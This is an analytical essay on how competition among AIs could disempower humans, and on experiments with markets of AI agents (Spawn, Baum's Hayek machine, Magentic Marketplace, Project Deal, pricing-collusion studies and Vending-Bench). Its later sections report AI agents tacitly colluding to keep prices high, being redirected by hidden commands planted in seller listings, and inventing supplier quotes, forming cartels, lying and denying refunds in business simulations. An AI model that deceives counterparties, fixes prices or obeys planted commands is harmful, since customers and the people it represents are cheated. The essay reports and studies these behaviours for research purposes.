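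Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people now partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need people to function, which is less visible. Shops sell coffee to ordinary customers because those customers have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Governments educate citizens partly because they depend on skilled taxpayers. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AIs do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police, these reasons all weaken together.

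The extropian use of Hayek has a serious problem, because prices guide producers towards whatever buyers will pay for, and those buyers need not be human. If AIs and the companies they run did most of the spending, a market could work just as Hayek described and still devote nearly all production to building computers for them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what happens. In the absolute case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Culture could follow a similar path. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. A belief that spreads mainly among AIs would not face that limit.

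Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose influence even if an elected government taxed the AI economy and paid everyone an income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have little material reason to listen to citizens who all depended on it for money. They compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens' consent.

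Norway is an exception, since it has earned vast sums from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries should secure political rights before their citizens lose economic importance. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, and Norwegians still serve in its army. Its example shows that a large outside income need not ruin a democracy, but leaves open whether democracy could survive once citizens contributed almost nothing.

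Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps because, as in Bostrom's argument about neighbours, a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind those that do not. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

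Gradual disempowerment may not go as smoothly as feared, though. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it assume uninterrupted technological progress while people slowly lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, because people who lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and could use them to slow AI down. Gradual disempowerment can succeed only if each step is small or attractive enough that people do not resist until resistance no longer works.

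### Whether slow growers could live on a head start

Humans own nearly everything now, but a head start delays the result without changing it, unless something stops the competition. In the growth example, if the eudaemonic agents began with 1,000 times as much as the multipliers, the multipliers would need about 756 periods to catch up. With a millionfold lead, it would take about 1,513.

The eudaemonic agents' share could stop shrinking once no unclaimed resources remain. If everything had an owner after 100 periods, eudaemonic agents who had started with an equal share would hold about 29% of the total. They could keep that share forever if nobody took it from them and they lived within their income. This requires three things. Property rights must hold against much more productive neighbours, a condition Grace and Assadi tried to establish for human owners. The slower group must also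 get a reasonable share of new territory before faster groups claim it. And its members must not sell their holdings or gradually adopt their neighbours' values.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained rich for generations, so the example supports the fear that humans' share will shrink better than the fear that they will be ruined.

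Patient agents might do better by postponing their enjoyment, an idea Assadi traces to Carl Shulman. Agents who care about the distant future could reinvest everything now, grow at the full 10%, and turn to what they value once they were safe. Competition would then not select against them. But they would be safe only once defence became much easier than attack. That may happen eventually, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. The agents would also have to keep their original purpose while behaving exactly like multipliers for an enormously long time, with no chance to practise what they were saving for.

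### Whether the traits people value would stay useful

Competition removes only what does not help a firm compete. Friendship may help people trust each other enough to work together, and curiosity and play may lead to inventions that a worker without them would miss. If so, a firm that removed these traits from its workers would lose to one that kept them.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is hopeful about kindness in particular. It argues that "niceness" can win if we assume that people are, for example, only 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. This could be enough to solve the fish farmers' problem, where a few people willing to punish cheats at a loss to themselves can keep the rest honest. Over hundreds of periods, however, kind agents can keep up with completely selfish ones only if their kindness also benefits them. Agents who gave away 5% of their income with no benefit to themselves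 would grow at 9.5% per period instead of 10%, and after 500 periods they would have about a tenth as much as the completely selfish.

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* uses a 1967 experiment to show how quickly selection can remove what is no longer useful. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put genetic material from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer had to infect a cell or build a protective coat, so shorter ones that copied faster took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. Sotala expects technology to free minds from their constraints in the same way, and doubts that even a singleton, a single decision-making power over the whole world, would prevent it.

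Spiegelman's experiment shows that a trait can disappear quickly once it has no use, but not which human traits will lose theirs. It selected only for copying, while an economy rewards whatever its buyers want, and similar selection in richer environments also produced eyes, birdsong and people. This reply succeeds only if the valued traits remain the cheapest way to do some job, even when engineers can design a substitute. Friendship would have to do its job more cheaply than an enforceable contract, and curiosity more cheaply than a search program that feels nothing. Some traits may meet this condition, but it would be surprising if all did.

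### Whether different descendants are a loss

Hanson questions whether people should be so alarmed by a change in values. Values have changed greatly over history, and a medieval peasant would probably find much of modern life wicked or pointless. Hanson considers it normal for descendants to have strange values, with or without AI. He thinks people who demand that the future share their tastes want control over their descendants that no earlier generation had.

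This argument works well against someone who objects only because future minds would not care for sport or marriage. Most people today are glad that their ancestors could not fix everyone's values in place. But we judge the past by our own standards, so we approve of changes that led to us. All those changes also took place among people with much the same brains, who continued to love their children, make jokes and feel pain, so past experience is a poor guide to changes that could remove any of these.

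Bostrom denied that winning a competition makes the winner deserving. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. Hanson can accept this and still think that his digital workers, who would be conscious and would want to live, are worthy successors. His view therefore depends on a moral claim and also on the empirical claim that competition would keep producing beings whose lives are good for them. It gives no reason to welcome the mindless outsourcers, who would have no lives of their own.

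According to Kulveit and colleagues, Hanson has warned since 2023 that modern culture could drift into catastrophe because too little selection now weeds out harmful customs. Bostrom feared instead that selection would remove what is good. Both could be right, because selection preserves whatever helps a group last, whether or not people value it.

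## How markets of software agents behave when tested

Most of the disputes so far concern AIs that nobody has built, but programs have traded with one another in experiments since around 1990. Many of the recent traders are language models that can bargain in ordinary sentences. The experiments are small, but they raise doubts about whether such markets meet conditions that the first welfare theorem assumes, for example that buyers are well informed and that sellers cannot keep prices above competitive levels.

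### Markets inside computers

An early test of the agoric idea was Spawn, a system that sold the idle time of office workstations. Each task had a budget in an artificial currency and bid for time on a machine, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) ran simulations on the system to study whether prices settled, how fairly the market divided computing time, and how well money worked as a way to set priority. According to Tech Monitor, a user in a hurry could get ahead of others by bidding high, while time was free when nobody was waiting.

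The same report did not settle where the currency would come from, but suggested that some higher authority might set priorities or give each user a budget. This gap is important because, while Spawn's prices could direct computing time to the highest bidder, somebody outside the market still had to decide how much each user could bid.

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum used a market to make programs learn. His "Hayek machine" contained many small rules that competed to solve puzzles, such as rearranging blocks into a given stack. At each step, the rules bid for control of the puzzle. The winner paid its bid to the previous owner, made its moves, and sold control to the next winner. The rule that owned the puzzle when it was solved collected the reward.

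If the reward is 10, the rule that makes the last move can pay 9 for control and still earn 1. The rule before it can then pay 8, and the one before that 7, for the same profit, and none of them needs to encode the whole solution. A rule that knocks the stack over cannot resell the puzzle for what it paid, so it eventually goes broke and disappears, while profitable rules pay for new variants.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that such an economy, starting from random code, learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle at most 8. They credited two principles, that everything has an owner and that trade never creates money. The second is the safeguard that Miller and Drexler proposed after EURISKO's rule learned to credit itself for other rules' work. The Hayek machine is good evidence that prices can coordinate very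 simple agents into a skilful system, although Baum chose the reward and his rules had no way to steal it.

### Shopping agents and what they know

Language models made a more realistic test possible. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft. Some agents shopped for customers, and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a place with live music and outdoor seating. The shopping agent could search, ask businesses questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

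The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who gets everything they asked for at $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $15.

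When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total that customers could achieve, and did better than a shopper who knew which businesses were suitable but chose among them at random. This is a success for markets of agents, because the agents could find out by asking whether a restaurant had live music, which is the kind of local detail Hayek had in mind.

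Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves, although the leading models still beat a shopper who bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements. When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal buyer could never lose from having more options, since they could ignore the extra ones. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found, and they often chose the wrong ones.

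They also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. If the competing offers were equally good, the customers lost nothing by this. But where offers differ, this habit would reward sellers more for quick replies than for good food or low prices.

All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well compare offers more thoroughly. Agents' dependence on search will probably last longer. Whoever runs the search tool decides which sellers an agent finds, which gives the operator a good deal of power over the market even though it doesn't buy or sell there.

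### Sixty-nine people and their belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then had an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, but people were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

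Anthropic also ran the market three more times without carrying out the deals. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rather than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

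There were 186 deals among 69 people, so each person took part in about 5.4 on average. A disadvantage of around $2.50 a deal would cost someone with the weaker agent about $14, a noticeable share of a $100 budget. But people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each person had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

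Competition drives out bad products only if customers can recognise them. A person who sees one deal can't tell what a better agent would have got. Somebody could sell comparisons, such as the average prices each model obtains, much like those Anthropic published. These would help people choose between agents, but would not help those who cannot afford the better one. A rich person with a strong agent would then have an advantage in every transaction, including those with people who are poorer partly because their agents are weaker.

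### Sellers that keep prices up

Collusion is the best-studied failure in markets of agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not tell them to cooperate, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

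In this market each product costs 1 to make. If each firm did the best it could against the other in a single round, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The demand formula used in the experiment gives these profits per round:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
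| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Firm A gains about 7 by undercutting for one round, but loses more than 11 in every later round in which both firms charge the competitive price. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma that More relied on when he argued that long lives would make people cooperate. Here the two sellers cooperate by keeping prices above the competitive level, so their customers pay more.

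In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices typically ended up above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions affected prices. Agents told that lower prices sell more units charged 1.69 on average, while those whose instructions stressed profit charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-stressing version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

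The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, sometimes warning against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round of each run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. This experiment is better evidence of an effect than the notes alone, which mentioned price wars in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences.

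Agents have also avoided competing by dividing the market between them, as *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found in an experiment with several goods.

A defender of markets would answer that high prices attract rivals, and the experiment offers some support for this. When an agent with the profit-stressing instructions faced one whose instructions mentioned undercutting, the second charged less and earned more. But the experiment always had two sellers, and nobody could enter. It shows that two agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but it didn't test whether twenty could do so in a market open to newcomers.

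### What sellers can see

Collusion also depends heavily on how people set up the agents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where collusion should be especially hard to sustain. The two sellers offer identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one, so a seller can win the whole market with a tiny price cut. Most ordinary learning algorithms eventually charge little more than cost in such a market, although some take millions of rounds.

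Language-model agents that saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round kept prices high. Similar agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, drove prices down towards cost. Bichler and colleagues then changed individual features of the high-price setup, in a market with less similar goods. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Results varied a lot between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

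Agents can also raise prices by learning how a rival responds. In one run, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after any sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the model matched the program's price exactly. The two split the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price. By round 21, both were charging the maximum.

Over 2,000 rounds, the competitive setup earned between 71% and 72% of total profits against four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. A firm can therefore have a selfish reason to adopt an agent that makes its market more competitive.

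These results complicate Hayek's account of prices. Hayek valued prices because they let people who know little about one another adjust to the same facts. But visible prices also let a seller see at once that a rival has undercut it, which makes retaliation easier. Human sellers can use prices this way too. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority started publishing the prices that individual suppliers of concrete charged, hoping to increase competition, and within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20%.

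The remedy of hiding prices from rivals is hard to apply in a shop, because customers need to see prices to compare them and a rival's agent can pose as a customer. Regulators could instead limit what a pricing agent may use, or how often it may change its prices. They would then have to inspect how firms run their agents as well as the agents' instructions, which in these experiments never mentioned collusion.

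Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have already adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

### Lies and broken promises

Miller and Drexler relied on customers being wary of cheats, but whether agents are wary enough depends on the model. In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Other businesses hid commands in theirs, such as telling shopping agents that they must always choose this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. Agents using GPT-4o and two small open models often made all their payments to the cheat when given hidden commands.

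Agents that sell also need to guard against manipulation. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. The business became profitable in a second phase, which used newer models and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors.

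By 2026 the more worrying tests involved agents that were too ruthless. In the current version of Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial and the main score is an average over five runs. In the "Arena" version, several agents compete at the same location and can write to one another.

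In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices, but according to Inc., Andon Labs found that it had made the quotes up. It also organised a price cartel with rival machines. Opus 4.8, released in May, formed fewer cartels but also earned less, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. That summer, Claude Opus 5 finished the simulated year with a record average balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented supplier bids during the test.

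The evidence that dishonesty raises profits is mixed. Successive models differ in many ways besides honesty, so a more honest model's lower score doesn't show that honesty lowered it. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. The simulation also rewards only money, and a model that recognises it as a simulation may behave differently in a real shop.

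Cartels are also vulnerable because a member can gain by undercutting the agreed price. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a later Arena test in which three models were all buying drinks for $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose 300 customers each buy one drink from the cheapest machine. If all three models keep the agreement, each sells 100 drinks and makes a $65 profit. Sol could sell all 300 and make $192 by charging one cent less.

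The betrayal was dishonest, but cartels often collapse this way, which benefits customers. Human courts encourage this by refusing to enforce agreements between sellers to keep prices up, though they do enforce a seller's promise to a customer. Bell's system of private law might not make that distinction. Two sellers could agree in advance on a private court that upheld price agreements, and their customers, who would not be party to the contract, would have no say in the choice. Preventing price-fixing would then depend on the threat of new competitors instead of competition law.

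### Secure property and short lives

Almost none of these experiments gave an agent a chance to steal. In the Microsoft market, the platform handled every payment. In Project Deal, the agents traded for colleagues who handed over the goods in person, and Anthropic, their employer, settled the accounts. Anthropic notes that there are no legal frameworks yet for AIs that transact on people's behalf, but its employees could still rely on ordinary law and would keep seeing each other at work. The successes therefore show that agents can trade well when somebody else protects property. They don't show whether much stronger AIs would respect human property, which Hanson, Grace and Assadi tried to establish by argument.

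The markets were also too brief and too simple to produce some of the effects the extropians hoped for. Project Deal lasted a week. The agents in the Microsoft market did not learn from one purchase to the next, so a dishonest restaurant could not lose its reputation. Longer trials with reputations might produce more honest behaviour.

Longer trials might also reveal dangers that the short ones missed. In the short trials, no agent could spend its profits on running more copies of itself, as Miller and Drexler imagined successful programs doing. If agents could, the most profitable behaviour would spread, whether it was good service or skilful lying. Baum's rules did multiply in this way, but they could bring in money from outside only by solving a puzzle. In a market with human customers, money also comes from people who have misunderstood what they are buying.

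### Whether a designed market is a spontaneous order

Researchers designed all of these markets, but many future ones may emerge without a designer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It distinguishes markets that people create on purpose from those that emerge as many firms and users deploy agents separately. It also classifies markets by how "permeable" they are, meaning how much events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. Magentic Marketplace was designed, and it was almost sealed off because its restaurants did not exist. Airlines that adopt pricing agents one by one contribute to a market that nobody designed and that affects every passenger.

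The paper predicts that the present course will lead to a large, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy, and recommends designing safeguards before that happens. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to intervene in time. For example, on 6 May 2010 automated trading worsened a stock market fall that at one point took the Dow Jones index down about 9%. Most of the plunge and recovery took place within about half an hour. American regulators then introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

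A designed market can still be a spontaneous order in Hayek's sense. In his later work he accepted that people could deliberately make the rules of such an order, as long as the rules were general and left the particular outcome to those who followed them. Bansal and colleagues wrote the rules of their market but did not decide which customer bought from which restaurant. A platform that adjusted its rules until a chosen seller won would be closer to a constructed order, even if every sale were voluntary.

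There is no sharp line between choosing a market's rules and choosing its outcome. A search ranking applies to everyone, but its designer may know whom it will favour. Designers of agent markets can run thousands of simulations before they choose a rule, so they can predict its effects far better than a legislator could in Hayek's time. The better their predictions, the harder it is to claim that they chose only the rules and left the outcome to the traders.

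These markets may also still need a designer, even if they are called spontaneous. Agents in the pricing experiments set their own prices, and no planner told them what to produce. But whether customers paid competitive or near-monopoly prices still depended on what the agents could see and how often they could act. Competing platforms might discover good rules by trial and error, as More would have hoped. But a platform that earns a percentage of each sale may profit from higher prices, so the most successful platforms may not have the rules that are best for buyers.
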